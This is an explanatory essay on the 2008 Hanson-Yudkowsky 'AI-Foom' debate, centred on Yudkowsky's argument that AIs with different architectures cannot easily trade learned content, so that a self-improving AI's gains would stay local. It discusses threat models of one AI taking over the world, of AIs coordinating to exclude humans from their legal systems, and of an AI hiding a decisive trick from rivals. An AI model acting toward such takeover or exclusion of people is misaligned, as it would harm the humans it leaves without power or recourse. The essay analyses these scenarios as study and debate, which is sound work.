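# Yudkowsky's argument that AIs with different architectures cannot easily trade what they learn

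## What were Yudkowsky and Hanson arguing about in 2008?

In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned, or to sell one another improvements to their own code. He concluded that if one AI began improving itself very quickly, the gains would probably stay inside that system instead of spreading through an economy of AIs. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He expected AI developers to share standards and content, so that no project would pull far ahead of the rest.

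In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson were the main writers on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that, according to the EA Forum, started in November 2006. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but on this subject he drew mostly on the economics of growth. Yudkowsky worked at the research institute he had founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of how to build an AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes.

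They debated this in dozens of posts, most of them from November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The trading argument appears about two thirds of the way through, in Yudkowsky's "Permitted Possibilities, & Locality" of 3 December. MIRI later published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with minor corrections, the authors' comments under each post and a transcript of their live debate in June 2011. Both men returned to the subject later, and LessWrong's index page, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, lists further posts from 2014 and 2017.

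### How fast, and how local

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that AI development would likely bring "a fast, local increase in capability". The bloggers called this FOOM. It would come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses its abilities to improve its own design, becomes more able, and uses that greater ability to improve the design again. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours. A takeoff is local if it happens inside one AI or project and leaves all the others behind. In a distributed takeoff, capability may rise just as quickly, but many AIs, firms and people improve together because they trade with one another.

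Hanson mainly attacked "local", whereas most critics, Yudkowsky noted, attacked "fast". Hanson himself expected fast growth. He had studied the jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry, and thought another might arrive within a century, take a few years at most, and leave an economy that doubled every week to every month, compared with about every two decades now. He also disputed Yudkowsky's speeds, writing that a single machine going from insignificance to world domination in about a week was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. But when he tried to wrap up the discussion on 7 December, he called locality "the real sticking point", and when they debated again in 2011, he again granted that growth could be very quick and asked how local it would be.

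Yudkowsky was also flexible about speed, writing on 11 December that a FOOM that took two years would support his argument as well as one that took a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local FOOM, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

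Hanson also tried to quantify the disagreement. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 10%. That guess was only a lower bound, and thirteen days later Yudkowsky called a fast, local takeoff likely.

In Hanson's picture, AIs and their owners depend on one another, so they have a selfish reason to uphold property rights and keep agreements, and the same rules protect humans. An AI that grew without needing anyone would have no such reason, and only its values would restrain it. Yudkowsky thought that whether one AI grew alone or many grew together would determine who ended up with power, but that humans could lose in both cases. He feared that a population of advanced AIs could easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems.

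### What keeps competitors close together

Hanson's first post, on 12 November, described an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. This is a local takeoff without AI. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use the team's own tools to build better ones, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

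Four days later, in "Friendliness Factors", Hanson generalised the point to firms racing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. He listed fifteen influences on how much better the best product will be than the second best or the average. Some widen the gap, such as unequal resources, early wins that help a firm win again, and a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Others narrow it. When firms buy inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers also gain. When information leaks, rivals can copy the leader. Leaks help rivals more when firms share standards and design features, because rivals can then understand and use what they learn. A stolen blueprint, for example, is of little use to a factory whose machines cannot make the part.

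A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on whether improvements spread between projects. Suppose the leading AI project doubles its capability every month. If its rivals get every improvement a week later, its lead stays below 20%. If they get none and double only every two months on their own, the leader is 64 times ahead after a year. The leader grows at the same rate in both cases, but the takeoff is distributed in the first and local in the second. Speed still matters because it determines how far behind a delay leaves the rivals. At one doubling a month, rivals who copy everything a full year late trail by a factor of about 4,000.

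Hanson drew his evidence from the same history that informed his growth forecasts. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but those who came second to farming and industry fared far better. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily, in part because people shared more standards. The pattern is suggestive but rests on a handful of cases, and in 2013 Hanson described the past jumps in growth as a "useful, if weak" guide to this kind of event.

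In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky first said it should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was "structure variance", meaning that the more differently the competitors are designed, the more their results will differ. He thought this might also work against shared standards. "Permitted Possibilities, & Locality", published about two weeks later, seems to develop that one line into a full argument.

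Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that differences in design block copying and that copying keeps rivals close together. On 22 November he described the route to machine intelligence he thought most likely, the em or upload, which is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. He wrote that if there were many very different ways to emulate a brain, rivals would have to retool before they could copy whichever one worked. But he could not think of that many ways, so he found it hard to see the leader getting much more than a year ahead. The two men disagreed about how different the designs would be, and about how much of an AI's ability lies in parts that can move from one design to another.

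### The economy of AIs

Yudkowsky's post of 3 December describes the future he believed Hanson expected from AI other than ems. In this future, there is a large and varied population of AIs, none of which can do everything a human does. Each is at or above human level in the domains it was built or trained for, and has something like common sense only in those domains. Together, though not individually, they may outdo any one person. They trade knowledge, and even skills, widely. The AIs, their human owners and the surrounding economy go through a FOOM collectively, because no one agent could do all the work. The benefits flow through a worldwide network of suppliers and trading partners, in which today's people and companies may form a shrinking share. On a graph, growth still looks like compound interest, much as it does now, but with a substantially shorter doubling time.

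He attached a warning: he might well be criticising a straw man, he knew it, and this was his best guess. (Hanson, he added, had done the same to him.)

Hanson sketched his own view four days later, and it only partly matched Yudkowsky's guess. He described a large community of AI developers with real customers. Most of them stick to common architectural standards and share content, and their AIs improve mainly by accumulating more of it. In such a world, he wrote, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead". The AIs in this sketch need not be narrow specialists, and developers share with each other at least as much as the AIs themselves do. Yudkowsky's post also argues against narrow specialists, on the grounds that humanlike skill at one demanding job needs a whole mind behind it, but that argument may well not apply to Hanson's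 view. The argument about trade does apply, because both Yudkowsky's guess and Hanson's sketch need something useful to pass from one system to another.

Yudkowsky and Hanson used different words for this. Hanson divided a system into architecture, its most important and least modular features, and content, its many small modular ones. A feature is modular if someone can add it or swap it out without rebuilding the rest. Content includes facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but Hanson explained in a comment that it also includes whatever helps a mind focus its attention well, such as a sense of which patterns to look for in new data.

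Yudkowsky used the term "cognitive content" for what a system has learned, in the processed form the system uses. He gave the example of chess, where anyone writing a program can get a database of stored games, but those are raw data. The cognitive content is what a program has learned from the games, and nobody sold that off the shelf.

Hanson's "content" and Yudkowsky's "cognitive content" overlap but don't mean the same thing. Hanson defined content as modular, which makes it sound easy to move between systems. Cognitive content may be neither modular nor portable if each system stores what it knows in a form that suits only its own design. The two also disagreed about whether architecture or content matters more. Yudkowsky wrote that "Intelligence is mostly about architecture", while Hanson thought AI researchers were wasting their energy on architectures "in systems starved for content".

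### AI in 2008

At the time, there was no standard way to build an intelligent machine. In March 2008 the University of Memphis hosted AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the call for papers (*CFP*), Klein (2007) invited symbolic, connectionist, evolutionary, robotic, mathematical and integrative work, and anything "the conference organizers have never heard of". The organisers accepted 49 papers.

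The labels on that list stand for different ideas of what knowledge is. A symbolic program stores knowledge as explicit statements and if-then rules, while a connectionist one, or neural network, stores it in the strengths of the links between many simple units. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) covers programs that try to reproduce the main processes of human thought, and sorts them into symbolic, emergent (largely connectionist) and hybrid camps. By then, researchers had disputed for thirty years which of these, if any, correctly reflects human thinking. They also use the labels inconsistently. Two well-known systems, ACT-R and Soar, both mix symbolic and sub-symbolic parts, but only ACT-R's makers call their system a hybrid. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (2022) cites an estimate of around three hundred such architectures, about a hundred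 of them in active development. That count is later than the debate, but the variety has lasted, and work on ACT-R, which began in the early 1980s, was still going on in 2022.

Other researchers focused more on knowledge than on design. The best-known example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand so that many programs could use it. Hanson admired the project, but Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless.

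Yudkowsky had little time for most of the field. On 7 December he listed five popular plans for building AI that he saw as ways to avoid understanding intelligence:

- run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain
- wait for the internet to wake up
- type in enough common-sense facts
- scan a brain and copy it
- evolve a mind by brute force

He granted that the last two would eventually work. Neural networks, which have since taken over the field, were then one approach among several. When an acquaintance asked whether he was using them, he answered "emphatically not".

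Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence about whether AIs could trade what they learn from how scattered the AGI field was. He had seen the architectures presented at AGI conferences and found it very hard to imagine any two of them exchanging cognitive content directly.

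## Why did Yudkowsky think AIs would struggle to trade what they learn?

The variety of designs at AGI conferences was one piece of evidence in a longer argument. Over the previous two days Yudkowsky had explained why he expected an AI to improve itself very fast, and "Permitted Possibilities, & Locality" sets out which futures that analysis allows. The analysis allows a mind that starts out dumber than its programmers, but much faster, to climb all the way to superintelligence, but rules out a self-modifying AI that gets stuck at the level of a very smart human. Yudkowsky thought it also ruled out Hanson's economy of trading AIs, and he spent much of the post explaining why. He wrote that trading cognitive content between diverse AIs is "more difficult and less likely than it ...", though he didn't call it impossible.

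### A whole mind behind each skill

Yudkowsky first considered whether AIs would need to trade at all. He argued that any visible human ability is the final product of an economy inside one mind. He meant an economy of production lines, in which specialised parts of the brain process information and pass it along, not one of self-interested traders. A machine with humanlike performance in just one field would therefore be like a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

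Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a human in a job such as biology research without building something that could learn many other jobs too. In such work, people form new hypotheses, plan far ahead and draw on several fields at once. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is not a counterexample, because it played chess in a specialised and inhuman way.

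That is a reason to doubt that AIs will be narrow specialists who depend on one another, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will trade. People are generalists, and they trade all the time because it's easier to buy bread than to learn to bake. Most of the argument therefore depends on how hard it would be for AIs to trade what they learn.

### Two AIs and one apple

A new AI program in 2008 had to do its own learning, as with the stored chess games, and Yudkowsky thought that in the vast majority of cases this was easier than translating what another program had learned. Cheap computing strengthens the point, since it makes relearning easier but may do little to help with translation.

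Chess offers a partial counterexample. By 2005 programmers had computed endgame tablebases, which give the result of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. Chess programs of very different designs can look positions up in them, which makes tablebases close to off-the-shelf processed content. They are easy to share because a chess position and a result of "win", "loss" or "draw" mean the same thing in every program. But what a program learns about which positions are promising usually has no such common form.

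Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with two AIs running identical source code, a case where trading what they learn ought to be easy. Both see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on that concept. He wrote that their thoughts are now "effectively written in a different language".

As a crude example, suppose one AI files apples as item 612 and later adds the note "612 is edible". The other AI has met things in a different order, so its item 612 is door hinges. If someone copies the note across, the other AI will conclude that door hinges are edible.

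The two AIs can fix this by looking at the same apple at the same time. They can then match their concepts of the apple, and build a common language from many such matches. Yudkowsky granted that AIs with the same architecture and the same programmers might be able to share what they learn "with a fair amount of work". Sharing would presumably be harder for things that nobody can point at, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running.

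If the AIs have different architectures, such as a symbolic program and a neural network, there may not even be an item 612 to match. Yudkowsky thought it would take an immense amount of work to set up a language in which two such systems could tell each other plain facts, and that sharing cognitive content would be harder still.

The apple example applies only to AIs that learn separately. If a developer trains one AI and then copies it, the copies share every concept the original had, and only what they learn afterwards needs translating.

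### Selling a code change

Yudkowsky expected the same barriers when AIs try to trade improvements to their own code. He wrote that it is much easier to modify your own mind than to sell the modification to "a friend who happens to be written on different source code". Suppose an AI speeds up its recall by reorganising the index to its memories. The new code refers to that index throughout, so an AI with no such index can't run it. It can use at most the general idea, and someone would still have to work out how to apply that idea to a different design.

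Yudkowsky accepted that ideas are easier to transfer than code. If an AI invented a new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform, it might be well worth selling. But he noted that only a few algorithms were in general use in the AI of his day. He also thought buyers would have to understand the algorithm, know what it was for and be able to engineer it into themselves. AIs that can do this can already do AI theory, the work of human AI researchers. In a post the day before, he had written that he expected "the real FOOM to occur" at the point where AIs had that ability.

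So Yudkowsky thought AIs would become able to trade insights too late for it to matter. They would have great difficulty trading improvements until they could do AI theory, and by then the takeoff would already be under way. This is one of the more fragile steps in his argument, because it assumes that explosive growth follows soon after the first AI learns to do AI theory. If AIs did useful AI theory for several years before growth became explosive, they could trade insights during that time.

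### Where the gains compound

Yudkowsky concluded that the improvements an AI makes to itself, and the compound interest on them, "are likely to stay local". He went further only once, saying that improvements would "definitely stay put" if the takeoff came in a world like that of 2008, where he saw AGI projects as having "completely incommensurable architectures".

He also thought that one mind could use knowledge better than a group could. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his technical report on the same questions, gives the example of a 1999 internet chess game between Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people voted on the World's moves, with help from several strong young players. They played far better together than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. The players could argue with each other, but none of them could copy their full understanding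 of a position into the other players' minds. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's forum during the game, which substantially weakened the evidence.

But even if nothing passes between projects, the leader doesn't necessarily pull away. Yudkowsky's post has no numbers for this step, so here is an invented example. Two projects start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0. The table shows their capabilities at time 0.9 under three growth rules, with all constants set to 1.

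| Rule for growth | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing; each grows in proportion to its size | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| No sharing; each grows in proportion to the square of its size | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| Full sharing; both grow by the square of their average size | 19.1 | 19.0 | 1.005 |

With proportional growth, the leader is still exactly 10% ahead at the end, even though its rival has learned nothing from it. Blocked trade therefore preserves the lead but doesn't widen it. The lead widens if there are also increasing returns, so that a project twice the size grows more than twice as fast. Under the squared rule, dA/dt = A², a project that starts at A₀ reaches 1/(1/A₀ − t) at time t. This becomes infinite at about t = 0.91 for the leader and at t = 1 for the follower. At t = 0.9, the leader has reached 110 and the follower 10. If the projects share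 everything, they grow by the same amount even with increasing returns, and the gap between them stays at its original 0.1.

The squared rule also follows from a model that Yudkowsky published two days after the post. He imagined chip designers who run as software on the chips they design. At first they need 18 months to double the speed of their computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine calendar months, and the one after that takes four and a half. If s is the speed of the computers, then ds/dt = s² in suitable units. Yudkowsky said the model was not remotely realistic. He noted that bottlenecks could hold speeds flat for a time and that physics would keep them finite. In the comments, Hanson pointed out that many loops of mutual improvement never produce accelerating growth.

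In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky compared human evolution with economic growth. The ancestors of humans kept drawing further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never spread to the chimpanzees. China's economy, however, was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. The comparison supports the idea that sharing lets those behind catch up, though neither case involves minds that redesign themselves.

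He still leaned towards a local takeoff, but by then mostly because he expected very high returns when an AI reinvests its gains in itself, and to a lesser degree because AI designs were so different. High returns also give the leader a reason to keep its discoveries secret even if it could sell them. His extreme example was a trick that leads to superintelligence within five seconds. An AI that found it would gain more by keeping it secret for those five seconds than by selling it at any price to an AI with different goals.

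More recent writers have asked the same question about countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the argument that growth may keep speeding up after AGI, which would make an early economic lead keep growing. RAND contrasts that kind of view with another, in which early advantages tend to erode because rivals invest and imitate.

### Was the AI of 2008 a good guide?

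Yudkowsky made three exceptions to his claim. AIs from one family of code might trade if their designers built them to do so. Major general algorithms might spread. And in the long run, translation problems probably wouldn't stop superintelligences. Before then, he thought, AIs would face a "hump" where greater sophistication makes sharing harder, and he wasn't sure they would get over it before a takeoff.

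The exception for AIs from one family could be very large. If most developers settled on similar designs, as Hanson expected, most AIs might belong to a few such families. Yudkowsky could treat the exception as a special case only because the designs he saw were so varied, and he said that anyone who expected this to change would have to give an argument for it.

The next day he repeated that anyone could look at the field and see that AI programs shared little cognitive content. But in the same post he warned that past data usually fit more than one explanation. For example, the steady improvement of computer chips could depend on the passing of years or on how much thinking researchers do. Both explanations fit the past data, but they give very different predictions once researchers think faster.

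Yudkowsky's own evidence has several possible explanations. If AI programs in 2008 shared little cognitive content, that may be because such content is inherently hard to move between programs. Or it may be that few programs had yet learned anything worth sharing, or that academics got more credit for a new design than for reusing an old one. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect that later, more capable AIs will also share little.

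Within six years the practice had changed in at least one field. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) reused features from OverFeat, a neural network trained to classify objects in photographs, for other visual recognition tasks, adding only simple classifiers. The resulting systems competed strongly with more sophisticated, highly tuned ones. OverFeat's features were much like the off-the-shelf cognitive content that Yudkowsky couldn't find in 2008. The result doesn't refute the apple example, because the researchers ran their images through OverFeat itself and did not move its concepts into a different network.

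The argument about code also leaves out human researchers. Yudkowsky asked whether AIs could trade improvements with each other, but people can carry an idea between two systems that have no common language. A programmer can read how a rival's system works, or change jobs, and rebuild the useful part in a different design. This takes time and loses some of the detail, but it needs neither compatible code nor an AI that can do AI theory. In an example from the 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared algorithmic improvements. This and Hanson's argument that designs converge had moved him significantly towards thinking that a takeoff shared by many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

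People matter less as carriers of ideas between projects as AIs take over the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once no human held the important knowledge, since stopping a company's AIs from leaking is much easier than stopping a whole industry of people. If so, human researchers would spread ideas well in the years before a takeoff and poorly during it. They could still affect the outcome by determining how close together the projects were when the takeoff began.

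### If the AIs do trade

Yudkowsky then considered what would happen if he were wrong about all of this, and a community of very different AIs could share content, code changes and insights from the start, so that each got most of its improvements from outside. "The humans are not out of the woods", he wrote, because people still could not use what the AIs were trading.

Yudkowsky thought ems (emulated human brains) would struggle to trade what they learn because a human brain is a huge mass of undocumented "spaghetti code" that was never designed for upgrades. For biological humans, he called the barrier "essentially absolute", because nobody can install a better algorithm in neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second. He compared humanity to a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology.

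An economist might answer with David Ricardo's nineteenth-century law of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work where it gives up least. By that law, there should always be something worth paying a human to do. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same law, unemployment shouldn't exist. It exists because employers have to do more than pay wages. They also have to deal with taxes and regulations, spend time training and supervising workers, and, above all, take the risk of trusting them.

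The time spent explaining a job and verifying the answer could easily cancel the gains from trade with a much faster mind. If an AI can check a page of figures in one second and a person needs ten minutes, the AI gains by handing over the page only if it spends less than one second explaining and verifying. Yudkowsky thought no AI would spend what felt to it like a year explaining an idea to a human who could barely grasp it, only to get back a slow and probably wrong answer.

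Yudkowsky was arguing that a distributed takeoff wouldn't be safe either. His argument doesn't make a local takeoff more likely, and he didn't intend it to. It is strongest when applied to wages. People who couldn't sell their work might still live on what they owned, including shares in the companies that ran the AIs, if the AIs upheld property rights as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky didn't want to rely on that. He wanted the first superintelligence to help people because it wanted to, whether or not they had anything to offer in return.

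## How did Hanson answer, and what did Yudkowsky say back?

Hanson replied three days later, on 6 December 2008, in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He accepted that the AI designs of the day had little in common, but he thought this would change. He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a dizzying variety of styles and then converges on what later seems the obvious one. His examples of styles that lost included steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail.

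Hanson argued that ideas vary most before anyone has built them. Once real products exist, people find out what works and benefit from using what everyone else uses. Competitors settle into small variations on a common design, and those who stick with an odd one tend to lose out. Hanson thought this hadn't yet happened in AI because visionaries and academics were building it, and they cared more about writing papers than about compatibility. Companies that sell software try much harder to match standards. He concluded that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

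This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's evidence from AGI conferences. It is a weaker answer to his example of two AIs and an apple, because those AIs already run the same code and still can't read what the other has learned. To share what they learn freely, AIs would need a standard way of storing it as well as a standard design.

Convergence also takes time. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, they were picturing different stages of AI development. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-of-a-kind research prototype, which might use published ideas and a few published software libraries. Hanson expected a large economy of smart machines, with strong pressure to match standards. He pointed out that the inventors of the car didn't have to worry about roads and filling stations, but the car industry does. Convergence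 comes too late to matter if a takeoff starts with a prototype, but most AIs may already share standards if it starts in a mature industry.

Hanson had long distrusted visions of self-sufficient technology. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he excerpted on the blog in November 2008, he argued that futurists keep imagining technologies that don't depend on outsiders, such as space colonies that supply themselves and factories that can make anything on the spot. He saw a takeoff inside one small group as another example. He wrote that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but that small connected groups are too, and remain far ahead.

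Yudkowsky offered a counterexample from computing. Although sending data costs almost nothing, a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. He said the example proved nothing, and it is weaker now because phones and laptops send many AI tasks to specialised chips in distant data centres.

### What a baby starts with

Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby is a good architecture fed on raw data, or whether its parents process the data first, though he warned that the analogy to babies was generally terrible.

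Hanson thought both were true. A baby has a good architecture and gets raw data, but its genes also give it a lot of information about which patterns to expect. Its parents then draw its attention to useful things and tell it a great deal. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that it would start with substantially less built in. Its programmers would have to supply a way to update beliefs on evidence, and the AI could work out much of the rest as it ran. Hanson was happy to build in good rules of reasoning, but he didn't think they would get an AI very far, and he thought it would still have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

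By the end of the exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky differed mainly about how much an AI would need to inherit rather than work out for itself. This matters for trade because developers gain a lot by pooling what they have if an AI must inherit most of what it needs, while an AI that learns quickly from raw data can manage without that pooling.

### Cyc

Hanson's model for pooling was Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense facts. He defended it in "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December, two days before Yudkowsky's post about trading. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify itself, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But Eurisko's progress slowed and then stopped. Lenat decided that it had known too little to keep improving, and that researchers put too much faith in architecture. He concluded that people should enter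 knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself.

Hanson conceded that Cyc covered only a small fraction of common sense, but he said nothing else came near it in size and scope. If knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, he argued, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Yudkowsky argued that AIs could not easily trade knowledge because translating it usually takes more work than relearning it. Hanson must have assumed that explicit, hand-written statements would be easy enough to translate.

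Programs like Cyc might well be easy to translate between, but Yudkowsky objected that they contained almost nothing worth translating. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play the same chess. In Cyc, a statement such as "apples are edible" might become "G17 is G52", and on Yudkowsky's view nothing else in the program would connect G17 with apples. He allowed that Cyc might understand the number four and a few other simple mathematical objects, but called the rest "fake knowledge". He added that you could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you couldn't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

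Hanson thought the test was unfair. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random symbol, you couldn't hold a conversation either. He also saw no reason to limit AI research to things a chimpanzee could learn. He didn't think anyone knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to develop first.

If Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, the content that is easiest to share may be the least useful. Almost any program can store a written sentence because the sentence doesn't include the skill needed to understand it.

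Hanson later retreated somewhat. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that Lenat had clearly thought Cyc might take off within fifteen years, and that it hadn't. Hanson replied that it had never been clear how much knowledge would be enough. Days later, in "Debating Yudkowsky", he wrote that Cyc had a lot of content but still didn't learn fast, and that perhaps Lenat had "sought the wrong content or format". Cyc was only one hand-built collection, so its failure doesn't show that content matters little. But if the format was at fault, that supports Yudkowsky's view that knowledge is hard to move because of the form in which a system stores it.

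### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson reduced the dispute to how powerful architecture is and how quickly someone could find new insights into it. He imagined one project finding twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubles the power of its system and gives it just enough extra ability to find the next. The system would become about a million times more powerful (2^20). Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

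He explained the target three days later. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI that could take it over would need about ten billion times the capability of one person, and it would start far less capable than a person. He put the total increase at more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about sixty doublings. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, but the difference hardly affects his point.

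Yudkowsky divided an AI's progress differently. He expected people to spend some years bringing it to a critical point, after which it would need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, and would then improve further. Hanson's twenty insights, at a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude, would cover even the top of that range. Whether twenty are too few depends heavily on where the count starts and stops. The two men also may not have been measuring the same thing, because Hanson meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output.

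Neither had strong evidence about how many such insights remained to be found. Hanson had looked at AI research and seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that building an AI would take about ten more major insights. He based this on what cognitive science had and hadn't explained, and admitted that it was one of his more intuitive judgements.

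Yudkowsky also expected a large gain from hardware, because a computer chip ran at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. Hanson answered that every competing AI team would have the same chips. That seems right for a contest between AI projects, but it would not reduce any advantage the chips gave AIs over humans.

### Learning without trading partners

On 8 December, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky tried to find the root of the disagreement. He thought Hanson treated AIs as black boxes that were much like people, only cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky wanted to look inside and ask what happens when someone makes the mind bigger or faster, or redesigns it. Four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Ten thousand researchers also can't do in one year what a hundred can do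 in a hundred years. If better minds matter so much more than extra minds, the size of Hanson's sharing community is less of an advantage.

Hanson replied that economists model improvements to products all the time. He wrote that his account already included bigger and better-designed minds, as "mind parts that can be bought or sold". But this assumes a market in mind parts, which Yudkowsky had argued would be hard to create.

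In "Two Visions of Heritage", on 9 December, Hanson described humanity's inheritance, from the design of cells to the habits of industrial economies, as mostly a steady accumulation of content. He expected AIs to inherit it too, perhaps when people moved the contents of emulated human minds into new architectures. He described Yudkowsky's AI as reinventing everything using only its architecture and raw data.

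Yudkowsky protested that this didn't represent his views "even poorly", and two days later he listed them in "What I Think, If Not Why". He thought a well-designed mind would still need some data to learn from, but much less than a human needs. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and later it could draw on a huge pool of electronic data. He thought these local supplies would be enough. In 2011 he imagined an AI downloading whatever it wanted from the internet and absorbing it very quickly.

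Hanson had argued that an AI needs a great deal of content, and that AI developers therefore have a reason to share. Yudkowsky's strongest reply is probably that an AI that could read well enough might learn much of what humanity knows from public text. It would not need a common format or help from any other AI, and like a reader in a library, it would not have to offer anything in return.

The reply has limits, though, because rivals can read the same text, and the leader pulls ahead only if it learns more from it than they do. People also leave much of what they know how to do unwritten. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that most of the firm's employees were useful partly because they had learned a particular job from other people and from practice.

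### Chimpanzees, farmers and factories

Hanson also set out a historical test in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" on 4 December. He expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those during the farming and industrial revolutions.

In the 2011 debate he described what had happened each time:

- Early humans displaced their rivals, which had little way to share their technology or complement it.
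- Farming spread about half by farmers taking over new land and half by locals copying them and interbreeding with them.
- Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe a lead, but they needed a large economy around them, and others could copy what they did.

By 2013 he was describing this as a trend, in which each jump had spread its gains more equally than the last.

In 2011 Yudkowsky said that AI projects looked like species, such as chimpanzees, which share genes only among their own members. If he was right, Hanson's own test predicts a local takeoff. The test is useful for knowing what to look for, but people still have to find out how much AI projects can share.

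Another problem with using farming and industry as guides is that both spread between people, who all have much the same brain. Yudkowsky made a similar observation in 2011, when he told the audience that everyone they had ever treated as an ally or competitor had essentially the same architecture as they did. Of Hanson's three jumps, only the first set different kinds of minds against each other, and in that one sharing failed. The history fits both Hanson's view that sharing becomes easier over time and the view that sharing works well only between minds of the same design. These views lead to the same prediction if AI designs converge, but to opposite predictions if they don't.

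Yudkowsky had raised this kind of worry in "Underconstrained Abstractions", published on the same day as Hanson's test. He criticized, among other things, an economic model in which people create new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. A hundred old ideas allow 161,700 such combinations, so ideas soon outnumber the people to explore them. But he wrote that any theory in which good ideas outnumber people would fit the same data, so the data don't support the detail about combinations.

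Hanson answered that new concepts deserve less trust than those that hundreds of researchers have spent decades testing against data and against each other. He thought the economics of growth was the best place to find tested concepts for an event that would raise the growth rate of the whole economy. Preferring tested concepts is a sensible rule for choosing between theories, but growth economists had tested theirs on human economies, so those tests gave little evidence about trade between minds built to different designs.

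### What they later conceded

At Jane Street the two men also argued about leaks. Yudkowsky said he knew of no industry in which a few firms traded discoveries with each other but not with outsiders. He said firms either published their research or kept it secret, and he cited the US National Security Agency as evidence that an organisation willing to pay for secrecy could get it. Hanson replied that a company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because new employees will bring secrets from other companies. He argued that if two teams each have thirty insights the other lacks, neither is likely to be far ahead overall, but he granted that a big lead is more likely if only one insight matters.

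Hanson also described a case that he said fitted Yudkowsky's fears much better. An emulation of a human brain is useless until it is right, at which point it works as well as a person. If researchers could already scan brains, computers were cheap, and the only missing piece was a good model of brain cells, the first team to find that model could run a great many emulations at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other pieces were ready.

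The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided by the end. Hanson wrote that his win probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

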